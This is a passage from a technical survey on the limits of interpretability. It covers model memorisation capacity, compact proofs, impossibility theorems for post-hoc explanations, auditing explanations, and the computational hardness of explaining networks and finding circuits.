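In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and used random data to measure how much they can store. Random data have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict its training sequences better than chance only by storing information about them. The amount it has memorised is therefore the number of bits it saves in encoding those sequences. As the datasets grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6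 bits per parameter.

At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could store about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang assume, a person reading day and night would need more than six years to finish this much. If a model has filled its capacity with random data, its shortest exact description must be about that long, because a much shorter one could be used to compress the data, and random data can't be compressed.

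Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the figure with Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which came from experiments on artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter in 96 training runs on randomly labelled examples. These experiments used different data and training methods, so the figures are not directly comparable.

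*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured storage in adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. An adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits per parameter. The paper treats its estimates as lower bounds, because training was short and the method does not count partly learned sequences. In some runs the measured storage was zero even though the adapter had learned something. On a smaller model, training reduced the number of bits needed to encode unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840, but no training sequence fell below 704 bits, the threshold for the method to count it.

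Capacity is the most a model can store, which may be more than accuracy requires. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full, then begin to generalise and hold less information about particular training examples. This would make sense if a model has to find shared patterns once it runs out of room for separate cases. But general knowledge can also take up a lot of space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to store every fact in Wikidata, a public database.

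### The length of a proof about a network

Capacity does not determine how far people can simplify a particular network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies such simplification through proofs of a network's accuracy. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input.

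Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Each network has one attention head, which gives every number a weight and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. A number's weight grows about 3.4-fold with each increase of one, so the largest number usually dominates.

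Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by showing that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it is also right on the inputs that mix them. They shortened it further by replacing parts of the network with simpler approximations. To keep the proof valid, they had to assume that whatever an approximation left out would do as much harm as possible. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

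| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst case over groups of smaller numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the network | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Same approximations, with cruder limits on their errors | 2^22 | 0.0003% |

The second strategy takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Reducing the operations by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that the approximation matched more closely. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee therefore reflect how simple and how faithful an explanation is. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations*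 (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of explanations.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Each approximation leaves a small error. These errors do not build up much in the network, but nobody has a short explanation of why, so the proof must allow for the worst possible combination. In one part of the network, the resulting upper bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short explanation that people could understand.

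An explanation can be right even if its guarantee is weak. The sentence "the network outputs the largest number" is right on 99.92 per cent of inputs, but the proof of this is long. The experiments don't rule out a short proof with a strong guarantee, because nobody has shown that the 102 strategies include the best one.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes later work by Wu and colleagues on networks that learned the operations of algebraic groups. In that work, a more detailed explanation gave a better guarantee for the same length of proof. Before the 2026 paper, people had to write a separate proof by hand for each network and task. The paper outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the first network's internal values at many layers as combinations of a shared set of features.

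The paper tested this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The proof gave a useful guarantee for single layers of one type, but not for the full model. One source of error was that several features often affected the same neuron. With a penalty on such interactions, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered in the layer tested, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. No useful guarantee was expected for the full model, because a crosscoder identifies features but does not explain how the network computes one from another. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that the model contains detail that cannot be simplified.

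### Stored facts and opacity

A model that stores many unrelated facts has to be long, but each of its answers may still be easy to explain. In the cluster task, the learned model that stores 1,000 examples is a million bits long. But its answer to any input can be explained by giving the stored example that matched best and the number of positions that agreed. This local explanation is short and exact. It doesn't include which positions are fixed, but the model doesn't contain that information either.

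Other memorised labels have similar explanations. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the learner is much more likely to get it right when that example is in the training data than when it is not. People can therefore test the claim "the model gives this answer because of this training example" by retraining without the example. Finding these explanations for all 8,500 single examples is possible, but it would take at least 8,500 training runs, which is far too much computation for a large network.

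A neural network may spread one fact over many weights and use the same weight for many facts, so people may struggle to find a fact or to notice one they were not looking for. The memorisation theorems limit only how much information a model contains, not how the model arranges it. In some small networks, the information could still be recovered. Brown and colleagues trained these networks on artificial clusters and then tried to reconstruct, from the networks' outputs alone, training examples that had appeared only once. One simple attack, which searched for the input that the network rated most likely to belong to a given cluster, was very successful.

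## What explanations of single predictions can reveal about a model

Someone refused a loan by a model may only need to understand that refusal, not the whole model. Local post-hoc explanation methods aim to explain such single predictions. They take a trained model and one input and return something short, such as a score for each feature. Laws such as the EU's AI Act (Article 86) give people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. People who receive an explanation often also draw conclusions about other inputs, such as what the model would have done if their income had been higher. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that explanations from several popular methods support no such conclusion with certainty unless the user already knows that the model is simple in some way.

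### The candidates that an explanation leaves

Suppose the user knows only that the model f belongs to some class F, such as all decision trees. The user then sees the output f(x₀) on one input x₀, which leaves F_predict, the set of functions in F with that output at x₀. An explanation of that output narrows the set to F_explain, the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation would also be correct.

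Almost every explanation rules out some candidate models, but ruling them out may be useless. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A report that the gradient is zero at x₀ therefore rules out only the trees with a split exactly there. Moving that split very slightly gives a tree that is consistent with the report and agrees with the original on any finite random sample of other inputs.

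Günther and colleagues therefore compare the outputs that functions in the two sets can produce on a random sample of n inputs. An explanation is *informative* if, with positive probability, some function in F_predict gives outputs on the sample that no function in F_explain can match. It is *uninformative* if, with probability 1, every pattern of outputs that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. A method is informative for F if its explanations are informative for every f in F and almost every x₀, once n is large enough. It is fully uninformative if its explanations are uninformative for every f, almost every x₀ and every n.

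The explanation in the earlier example of a conjunction over 20 features passes this test. Once the user learns that the model answered "no" because it requires feature 7, they can infer that every input without feature 7 also gets "no". Before the explanation, as far as the user knew, some of those inputs could have got "yes". An explanation that only repeats the output fails the test, although it is perfectly faithful.

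### Four kinds of explanation

A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature at x₀. SHAP, a method based on game theory, gives each feature a share of the difference between the model's output at x₀ and its average output. It computes these shares by fixing some features at their values in x₀ and averaging over the others. An anchor is a box of inputs around x₀, together with its precision, the fraction of inputs in the box that get the same label as x₀. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different label from x₀. It is strong if no closer input has a different label, and weak if this isn't guaranteed.

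The main theorems assume that the data have a positive density, so no single input has positive probability:

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with bounded gradients; all polynomials | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a bounded rate |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
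| Anchor, precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor, precision 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Strong counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The SHAP result is the least obvious, because SHAP uses the model's outputs at inputs far from x₀. But the SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. A random sample almost surely contains no such inputs. A deep enough tree can therefore put a tiny box around each sample input, assign any output inside it, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same, without changing the SHAP values at x₀.

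Günther and colleagues state this theorem for outputs between −1 and 1, but they miss a small exception. If a model outputs 1 almost everywhere, its SHAP values show that its average output is 1. Any other candidate with the same SHAP values must then also output 1 almost everywhere, so the explanation is informative.

SHAP can also fail for simple functions when features depend on each other. Suppose two features are always equal, so the data lie on the diagonal of a square. SHAP combines the first feature of one input with the second feature of another, creating points off the diagonal that never occur in the data. Changing the model only at those points changes its SHAP values but not its outputs on the data. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is then fully uninformative even for functions that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid and average zero.

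Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals avoid these problems because they guarantee the label throughout a region. But ordinary search methods for counterfactuals are not guaranteed to find the closest one.

### A wiggle at the explained point

The proof for gradients is easiest to see with one feature x between 0 and 1. Suppose a model's score at x₀ = 0.5 is 0.2 and its gradient there is 1. If the user knows that the model is linear, these two values determine the model. Its score is 0.2 + (x − 0.5), which reaches 0.6 at x = 0.9.

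Now suppose the user knows only that the model is differentiable and within 0.001 of some linear function. One candidate for the true model is the falling line 0.2 − (x − 0.5), whose gradient is −1. To give it the reported gradient, we write t for x − 0.5 and add the wiggle

2t(1 − (t/r)²)²

wherever t is between −r and r, and nothing elsewhere. The wiggle is zero at x₀, but its slope there is 2, so the new function has the reported score and the reported gradient. With r = 0.001 the wiggle is never higher than 0.0006. Outside the range from 0.499 to 0.501, the function is still the falling line, and its score at x = 0.9 is −0.2 instead of 0.6. If positive scores mean approval, the same explanation fits two models that make opposite decisions there.

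If a sample input lies within 0.001 of x₀, we can choose a smaller r. The sample almost surely doesn't contain x₀, so some r is small enough.

Limiting the gradient does not help, because the slope in this example stays between −2.6 and 1 however narrow the wiggle is. Günther and colleagues use a sine wave for this case, and its gradient can exceed the limit. A wiggle that fades out gradually enough stays within the limit, so the theorem still holds.

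A limit on how fast the gradient can change does help. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the score at distance t from x₀ differs from the straight line by at most βt²/2. With β = 10, the score at x = 0.6 must be between 0.25 and 0.35. A narrow wiggle would break the limit because its slope changes sharply over a short distance.

A developer could also supply a limit on how fast the gradient changes as part of the explanation. Günther and colleagues prove that, for functions with bounded gradients, gradients become informative if each comes with such a limit and the radius within which it holds. The user still has to trust that both numbers are correct.

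### Several explanations at once

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations. This bears on the practice of averaging SHAP values over many inputs to get a picture of the whole model. The baseline is a user who sees only the model's outputs on the same inputs. For gradients, the proof adds a separate wiggle at each explained input.

Overlapping anchors are an exception. Suppose one box contains 3 per cent of all inputs, and two thirds of those get "yes". A larger box contains the first and covers 4 per cent of all inputs, of which three quarters get "yes". Inputs that get "yes" then make up 2 per cent of all inputs in the smaller box and 3 per cent in the larger one. The part of the larger box outside the smaller one holds 1 per cent of all inputs, so the two imperfect anchors together imply that every input there gets "yes".

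### Uninformative explanations that are still useful

Under the formal definition, a pattern of outputs counts as possible even if it is extremely improbable. For example, if an anchor has precision 0.99, then for any 20 new inputs from its box, some deep tree has this anchor and gives all 20 the opposite label, so the anchor counts as uninformative under the theorem. But the real model is fixed before the inputs are drawn, so the probability that all 20 get the anchor's label is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, and the probability that all 20 get the opposite label is 10⁻⁴⁰. Most users would find that anchor very informative.

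SHAP values can also reveal an exact fact about the whole model. Suppose a model outputs 1 for approval and −1 for refusal, and the SHAP values for a refused applicant add up to −0.6. The model's average output must then be −0.4, which means that it approves 30 per cent of applicants. The user can work this out even though the explanation counts as uninformative under the theorem.

A weak counterfactual might be that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £32,000 and everything else unchanged. This may be just what the applicant wants to know, but it fails the test, only because a random sample from a continuous distribution never contains that exact input. If incomes come in whole pounds and the other features are also discrete, the input can have positive probability, and the counterfactual then becomes informative, though it still doesn't guarantee what the model would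 decide for an income of £32,001.

Günther and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They leave to future research the case where users rule out functions as improbable, and they accept that local explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. They object to high-risk uses, where people need reliable conclusions. For those uses, the theorems are a fair warning about gradients and weak counterfactuals, which guarantee nothing about even slightly different inputs without further information. The warning is less convincing for almost perfect anchors.

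### How little an informative explanation may reveal

An explanation can also pass the test and be almost useless. In the gradient example, suppose the limit β is 10,000 instead of 10. The explanation is still informative, but it guarantees a higher score only for increases in x of less than 0.0002. If x represents incomes from £0 to £100,000, that is an increase of less than £20.

Trees are an even more extreme case. A tree of depth 20 has up to 1,048,576 leaves, enough to fit any labels on that many random inputs. A weak counterfactual uses one leaf, so it rules out no pattern of outputs on fewer than 1,048,575 other inputs, even though it counts as informative for trees of this depth.

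Even a complete description of a model can mislead a user about which features are related to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises proofs that gradients, SHAP and several other methods give importance to features with no statistical relation to the target. Suppose one sensor measures the target plus some noise, and a second sensor measures only that noise. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first predicts the target perfectly. Its gradient is 1 for the first sensor and −1 for the second, which describes the model exactly. But a user would be wrong to conclude from the second score that the second sensor is related to the target.

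### What the user already knows

Whether an explanation is informative depends on F, the user's prior knowledge, as much as on the model. Gradients are informative for polynomials of bounded degree with bounded coefficients, but not for the much larger class of all polynomials. They are also uninformative for some very small classes. For example, if the user already knows that the model is linear with a gradient of 1 in every feature, the gradient gives them no new information.

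A user who has the model's code and weights knows exactly which function it is, so F has one member and no explanation can be informative under this definition. Yet that user could still learn a great deal from a single sentence, since nobody can work out the behaviour of seven billion weights by reading them. The definition measures what follows logically from an explanation and doesn't account for the work needed to reach the same conclusion without it.

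Unlike an arbitrary differentiable function, a trained network with a fixed size, smooth components and a known limit on its weights has a limit on how fast its gradient can change over any bounded set of inputs. The wiggle at x₀ therefore cannot be arbitrarily narrow, and gradients are informative in the formal sense. But limits derived from the size of the weights multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers can magnify differences tenfold, the limit on the gradient alone is 10¹⁰, and the guaranteed range around x₀ is too small to be useful. The actual network may be far smoother than these limits guarantee, but only measurement can establish that.

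### Must a model with good local explanations be simple?

Günther and colleagues conjectured informally that a model with useful local explanations for every input must already be simple. Their theorems support part of this by showing that four common kinds of explanation need restrictions on the class of models. The theorems do not measure the complexity of individual models or cover every possible kind of explanation.

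The conjecture would be false if we replaced "useful" with "informative". Every decision tree, however deep, has a perfect anchor at almost every input, namely the box of inputs that reach the same leaf. For a tree of depth 20 with a million leaves, the anchor takes at most 20 tests to describe and is exactly right, but the average leaf contains only one input in a million. A perfect local explanation of a complex tree can therefore be short, but it may apply to very few other inputs.

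The conjecture may be true if a useful explanation must also cover many inputs. Even then, "simple" would have to be defined relative to a vocabulary, as it was for approximating a whole classifier with one shallow tree.

### Feature scores that do no better than guessing

Users often want to know specific things, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower the score a model gives them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied whether feature scores can answer such questions. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends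 only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input.

In the theorem, a user must use the scores to tell apart two kinds of behaviour near an input, such as rising and falling. Suppose the user follows a rule that leads them to answer "rising" at least 90 per cent of the time for every model that rises there. Then for some models that fall there, the user will also answer "rising" about 90 per cent of the time or more. A user who ignored the scores and answered "rising" at random nine times out of ten would do as well.

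With one feature, the SHAP score is the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose the baseline is uniform from −1 to 1, x is 0, and two models both output 0 at x. Within 0.2 of x, one model has slope 1 and the other has slope −1, so both models' outputs average 0 over that range. If each model's outputs average −1.25 over the other 80 per cent of the baseline, its overall average is −1, so both models get a score of 1. Changing a model's outputs far from x can produce any score without changing what the model does near x.

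The theorem assumes that the model's class is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, and that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood. This particular argument does not apply to gradients, because they do not depend on the model's outputs at distant inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient always distinguishes a model that is sensitive to a feature from one that is much less sensitive to it.

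This is again a worst-case result, but scores can be unreliable on average too. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the input x = 1 and models of the form ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score is positive when a is above 2.5, but the output rises with x at x = 1 when a is above 0.5. The score therefore has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time.

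The best evidence on whether the limit matters in practice comes from their tests on trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They checked whether a feature's score predicted which direction of change would raise the output, and whether it predicted if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

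These networks were small by current standards, and the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, which is not how most people would use an explanation of an image. Still, the results show that ordinary training does not reliably produce networks for which these scores can be used to answer such questions.

Another problem arises when several models fit the data equally well. If two features are nearly identical, one trained model may rely on the first and another on the second. If retraining switches the model from one to the other, a faithful ranking of the features by importance has to change too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

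To answer a specific question, the user can instead query the model directly. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit for each unit change in a feature, and the user wants to detect any output change of at least 0.01 as the feature varies over a range of 0.05. If there is such a change, the output must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range, because the feature must move by at least 0.01 for the output to return to that value. Eleven random queries then detect the change with a probability of about 91 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features.

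### Checking explanations from outside

Companies that provide explanations may have reasons to make them misleading. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked how many cases an outside auditor would need in order to check them. In their framework, an explanation, such as an anchor, consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. The explanation's local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the rule and the model differ. The auditor receives random inputs with their outputs and explanations, and tries to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above a chosen threshold.

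The difficulty depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region contains. If λ is one in a million and the auditor has 10,000 cases, a region of that size contains on average 0.01 other cases, so the auditor usually has no other case on which to check the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that when λ is small, the number of cases required grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer cases, every auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some model and set of explanations, even if the explanations are boxes with a single label. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/λ, so the bound is close to the best possible.

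The region an explanation covers can be tiny even when the model is simple. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives one label to the middle sphere and another to the other two. Suppose an explanation of a point on the outer sphere consists of a ball around the point and a linear rule. Either the rule is wrong on at least a sixth of the ball's inputs, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one input in 19,683 for ten features and about one in 1.2 billion for 20.

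The model depends only on the distance from the centre, so an explanation that can use that distance needs only one sentence. The regions are tiny because the explanations are restricted to linear rules, just as a disk looked complicated when described with half-planes.

These theorems apply to auditors who cannot choose the inputs. An auditor who can query the model as often as needed and generate realistic inputs inside a given region does not have to wait for random cases to fall there. About 1,000 queries would be enough to estimate one explanation's local loss to within roughly three percentage points. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that regulators should give a third party more access to the model. They add that a small local loss is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the model and still mislead people. SHAP is outside their framework because it does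 not specify a region or a rule.

### When explanations carry over to new inputs

Wide regions also help when a method must learn its explanations from limited real data. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) study methods that fit a simple function, such as a linear one, near each input. Such a function may match the model on the data used to fit it but fail on new inputs nearby. To measure this, they take a random input x, choose a second input close to it, and use the second input's explanation to predict the model's output at x. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the output, averaged over all such pairs.

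With high probability, the error of the simple functions used as explanations is provably no greater on new data than their error on the data used for fitting plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the complexity of these functions and shrinks as the neighbourhoods overlap more. In a simple case with linear explanations, it is roughly proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of examples in each neighbourhood. With 10,000 examples and neighbourhoods that each cover 1 per cent of the data, k is 100 and 1/√k is 0.1. If each neighbourhood covers only 0.01 per cent, k is 1 and the guarantee is useless. Wider neighbourhoods reduce the penalty, but they make it harder for a linear function to match the model.

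A second theorem gives an upper limit on the model's own error on new data, in terms of its training error, the error of its local explanations and a similar penalty. A model that linear functions match well over wide, overlapping neighbourhoods therefore comes with a guarantee of accuracy. This is almost the reverse of the claim that strong learners must be uninterpretable. But the theorem gives only an upper limit, so a model without such explanations may be just as accurate.

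Li and colleagues tested the bounds on neural networks trained on several tables of numerical data. For some neighbourhood widths, linear explanations remained accurate and the neighbourhoods overlapped enough for the penalty to shrink as the data grew. For images, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, so the bounds provide no guarantee. The bound on explanations also assumes that the explanations are fitted to examples that were not used to train the model. It limits only the average error, so the explanation a particular person receives may still be wrong.

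## Why explaining a fully known model can be computationally hard

An auditor who has a model's code and weights can run it on any input, but may still lack the computing time to explain what it does. One formal condition for interpretability is that an algorithm can answer questions about the model efficiently. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of model and proved that neural networks meet this condition less well than simpler models. Cryptography provides stronger examples of small programs that no efficient algorithm can analyze, if standard assumptions hold. These examples do not establish whether training ever produces such programs.

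### Two questions about one prediction

Barceló and colleagues consider models whose features and outputs are all yes-or-no. A sufficient reason for an output is a set of the input's features whose values fix that output, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a model refuses every loan applicant who has no guarantor and no savings. For an applicant with neither, those two features are a sufficient reason for the refusal. Barceló and colleagues ask how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient reason for an output and the smallest number of feature changes that would flip it.

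Finding the smallest change that flips the output and finding the smallest sufficient reason are both easy for a perceptron, which adds up points for the features and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose features A, B, C and D are worth 5, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the model outputs "yes" at 6 points or more. An input with all four features scores 11. We can flip the output with the fewest changes by removing the most valuable features first. The score is 6 without A, still a "yes", and 3 without A and B, so the smallest change is two features. We can find the smallest sufficient reason by choosing features in the same order. A and B together guarantee 8 points, while no single feature guarantees more than 5.

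A decision diagram is like a decision tree except that its branches may rejoin, and in this study no path may test a feature twice. To find the smallest change, an algorithm works up from the leaves, recording at each test the fewest features that would have to change to reach the opposite answer. The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find, even for an ordinary tree. The feature values tested along an input's path are always a sufficient reason, but some of them may be unnecessary. For example, if a tree tests A and then B on both branches but its answer depends only on B, the value of B is a sufficient reason by itself.

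| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these features fix the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that fixes it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these feature values get "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

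For coNP problems, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". Here, that proof is one input that has the given features but gets a different output. #P contains the corresponding counting problems. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions about whether some choice works against every response. Here, the choice is a set of features, and the responses are the ways of filling in the other features. Theorists believe that the complete problems in these classes have no polynomial-time algorithms, and that those in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than those in NP.

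The difficulty with trees comes from requiring the smallest sufficient reason. An algorithm can start with the features on the path and try removing them one at a time, leaving a feature out only if the rest still fix the output. Each check is fast for a tree, so the algorithm quickly finds a sufficient reason with no superfluous feature. A shorter reason may exist, but few users would need it. This shortcut fails for a multilayer network because even checking one proposed reason is coNP-complete.

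### A network that is easy to understand and hard to query

The proof for the smallest change, like Koch and colleagues' proof about decision trees, uses the fact that it is NP-hard to find a smallest vertex cover, which is a smallest set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. The model has one feature per vertex and answers "yes" only when the features present form a vertex cover. When every feature is absent, it answers "no". The smallest change that flips this answer is to add the features for the vertices in a smallest vertex cover, so finding that change is also NP-hard.

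Barceló and colleagues show that a network can imitate any circuit of logic gates, but a single hidden layer is enough to check that every edge in a graph has at least one endpoint present. For each edge between u and v, a hidden unit computes max(0, 1 − u − v), which is 1 if both features are absent and 0 otherwise. The network answers "yes" if all these units are zero. A graph with 100 vertices and 200 edges needs only 200 hidden units, but it has about 10^29 sets of 50 vertices. Existing solvers can still handle graphs of this size, which doesn't contradict NP-hardness because NP-hardness concerns how the worst-case time grows as graphs get larger.

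As with Koch and colleagues' rule, a drawing of the graph is enough to understand this network, since each hidden unit checks one edge. Its answers are also easy to justify. Two features are always enough to explain a "no", because some edge has both ends absent. A person can therefore read the network, although it fails the formal condition for interpretability on one question. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their condition is definitive, and they point out that the ranking of perceptrons and decision diagrams depends on the question.

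The smallest-change question is also strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6, if a further unproved assumption holds and the number of digits in each weight is limited. This comparison assumes that few features change, which suits a user who wants a short answer.

Explaining a vote among readable models can be as hard as explaining a network. In the vertex-cover rule, a tree with two tests can check each edge. If we add 199 trees that always answer "no" to the 200 that check edges, the majority vote is "yes" only when all 200 edge trees answer "yes". Finding the smallest input change that flips the answer is easy for each tree but NP-hard in general for votes of this kind. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies when such combined models can be explained efficiently.

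Questions about a whole model can be easier to answer than questions about one prediction. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares the two for trees, linear models and networks. In a decision tree, the smallest set of features that fixes the output on every input contains exactly the features that can ever change the output. An algorithm can find them by comparing each "yes" ending with each "no" ending and noting the feature whenever the two paths disagree on only one. This is fast, because a tree with 1,000 endings has at most 250,000 pairs to compare, whereas finding the smallest reason for a single output is NP-hard.

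*Hard to Explain* (2024) considers only realistic inputs, but this restriction does not always make explanation easier. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever feature 1 is present, and a separate network decides which inputs are realistic. If every realistic input has feature 1, the model answers "yes" on all of them, and no feature is needed to explain the answer. But checking whether any realistic input lacks feature 1 requires searching the second network, which is NP-hard in general even though the model itself is trivial.

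### Finding circuits inside a network

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about a network's internal parts. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it reproduces the network's output after all other neurons are removed. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete if the circuit must match the network on one given input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it must match on every input. The problems remain hard for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

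Several related searches are also NP-hard. One is for a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output. Another is for a small set that makes the network give a chosen output when a researcher copies in those neurons' values from a different input. But some useful searches are easy:

- To find neurons that are active on every input in one set and inactive on every input in another, it is enough to run the network on all of them and record the values.
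- To check whether an output survives the removal of any neurons from a suspect group, one can try every subset. A group of ten has only 1,024.
- A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output on a given input and comes with at least one neuron known to be essential to it, but it may contain many others that are not.

One way to find a quasi-minimal circuit is to remove neurons in a fixed order. If the full network gives the output and the empty one does not, at some point removing a single neuron changes the result. Binary search finds such a point among a million neurons in about 20 runs. The circuit may still contain 900,000 neurons when 50 would be enough, so quasi-minimality does not guarantee a small circuit.

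A popular automated method for finding circuits removes one component at a time and keeps the removal if behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue from these results that the method probably finds quasi-minimal circuits rather than minimal ones, because it runs in polynomial time. This would explain reports that such circuits contain unnecessary parts, fail on new inputs and vary with the settings.

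The explanation is plausible, but worst-case hardness cannot establish it, because a fast method can still solve most instances of a hard problem. A poor method can also fail on an easy problem. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes circuits easy to find, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also point out that the NP-complete versions can be translated into logic puzzles, for which good solvers exist. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for automated methods with provable guarantees.

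### Program obfuscation

Obfuscation makes the code itself hard to analyse, unlike in the vertex-cover example, where the code was readable and only the query was hard. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised program that rewrites a Boolean circuit, a program made of logic gates, as another circuit that computes the same function. If two circuits of the same size compute the same function and someone obfuscates one of them, no efficient observer can guess which one it was noticeably more reliably than by tossing a coin.

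For example, "(A and B) or (A and C)" computes the same function as "A and (B or C)". If the two versions are padded to equal size and one is obfuscated, nobody can efficiently work out from the resulting code which version the programmer wrote. More generally, nobody can efficiently learn anything from the obfuscated code that depends on how the programmer wrote the original.

This guarantee does not by itself make the new code unreadable. An obfuscator could go through all circuits from the shortest up and output the first one that computes the right function. Two equivalent circuits would always give the same result, so the guarantee would hold perfectly, yet the result may be clearer than the original. This obfuscator is far too slow to use, but if P = NP, a fast version would exist. To prove that obfuscated code resists analysis, theorists therefore also assume that one-way functions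 exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be.

Researchers began to study indistinguishability obfuscation in 2001, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient obfuscator from well-studied assumptions (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, 2024). The 2021 construction assumes that four problems are hard even for algorithms allowed somewhat more than polynomial time. One is learning with errors, which Vardi's theorem on decision trees also uses. The others are a similar problem with rarer errors, a problem about pairs of algebraic groups, and distinguishing the output of a very simple random-number generator from true randomness. Cryptographers widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

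Obfuscation can hide only functions that are hard to reconstruct from their outputs. Suppose an obfuscated program computes a conjunction over 20 features, and we have one input for which it outputs "yes". If we flip one feature of that input at a time and rerun the program, the output changes exactly when the conjunction mentions that feature, so we can recover the whole rule in 20 runs without reading the code.

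### What an efficient learner can output

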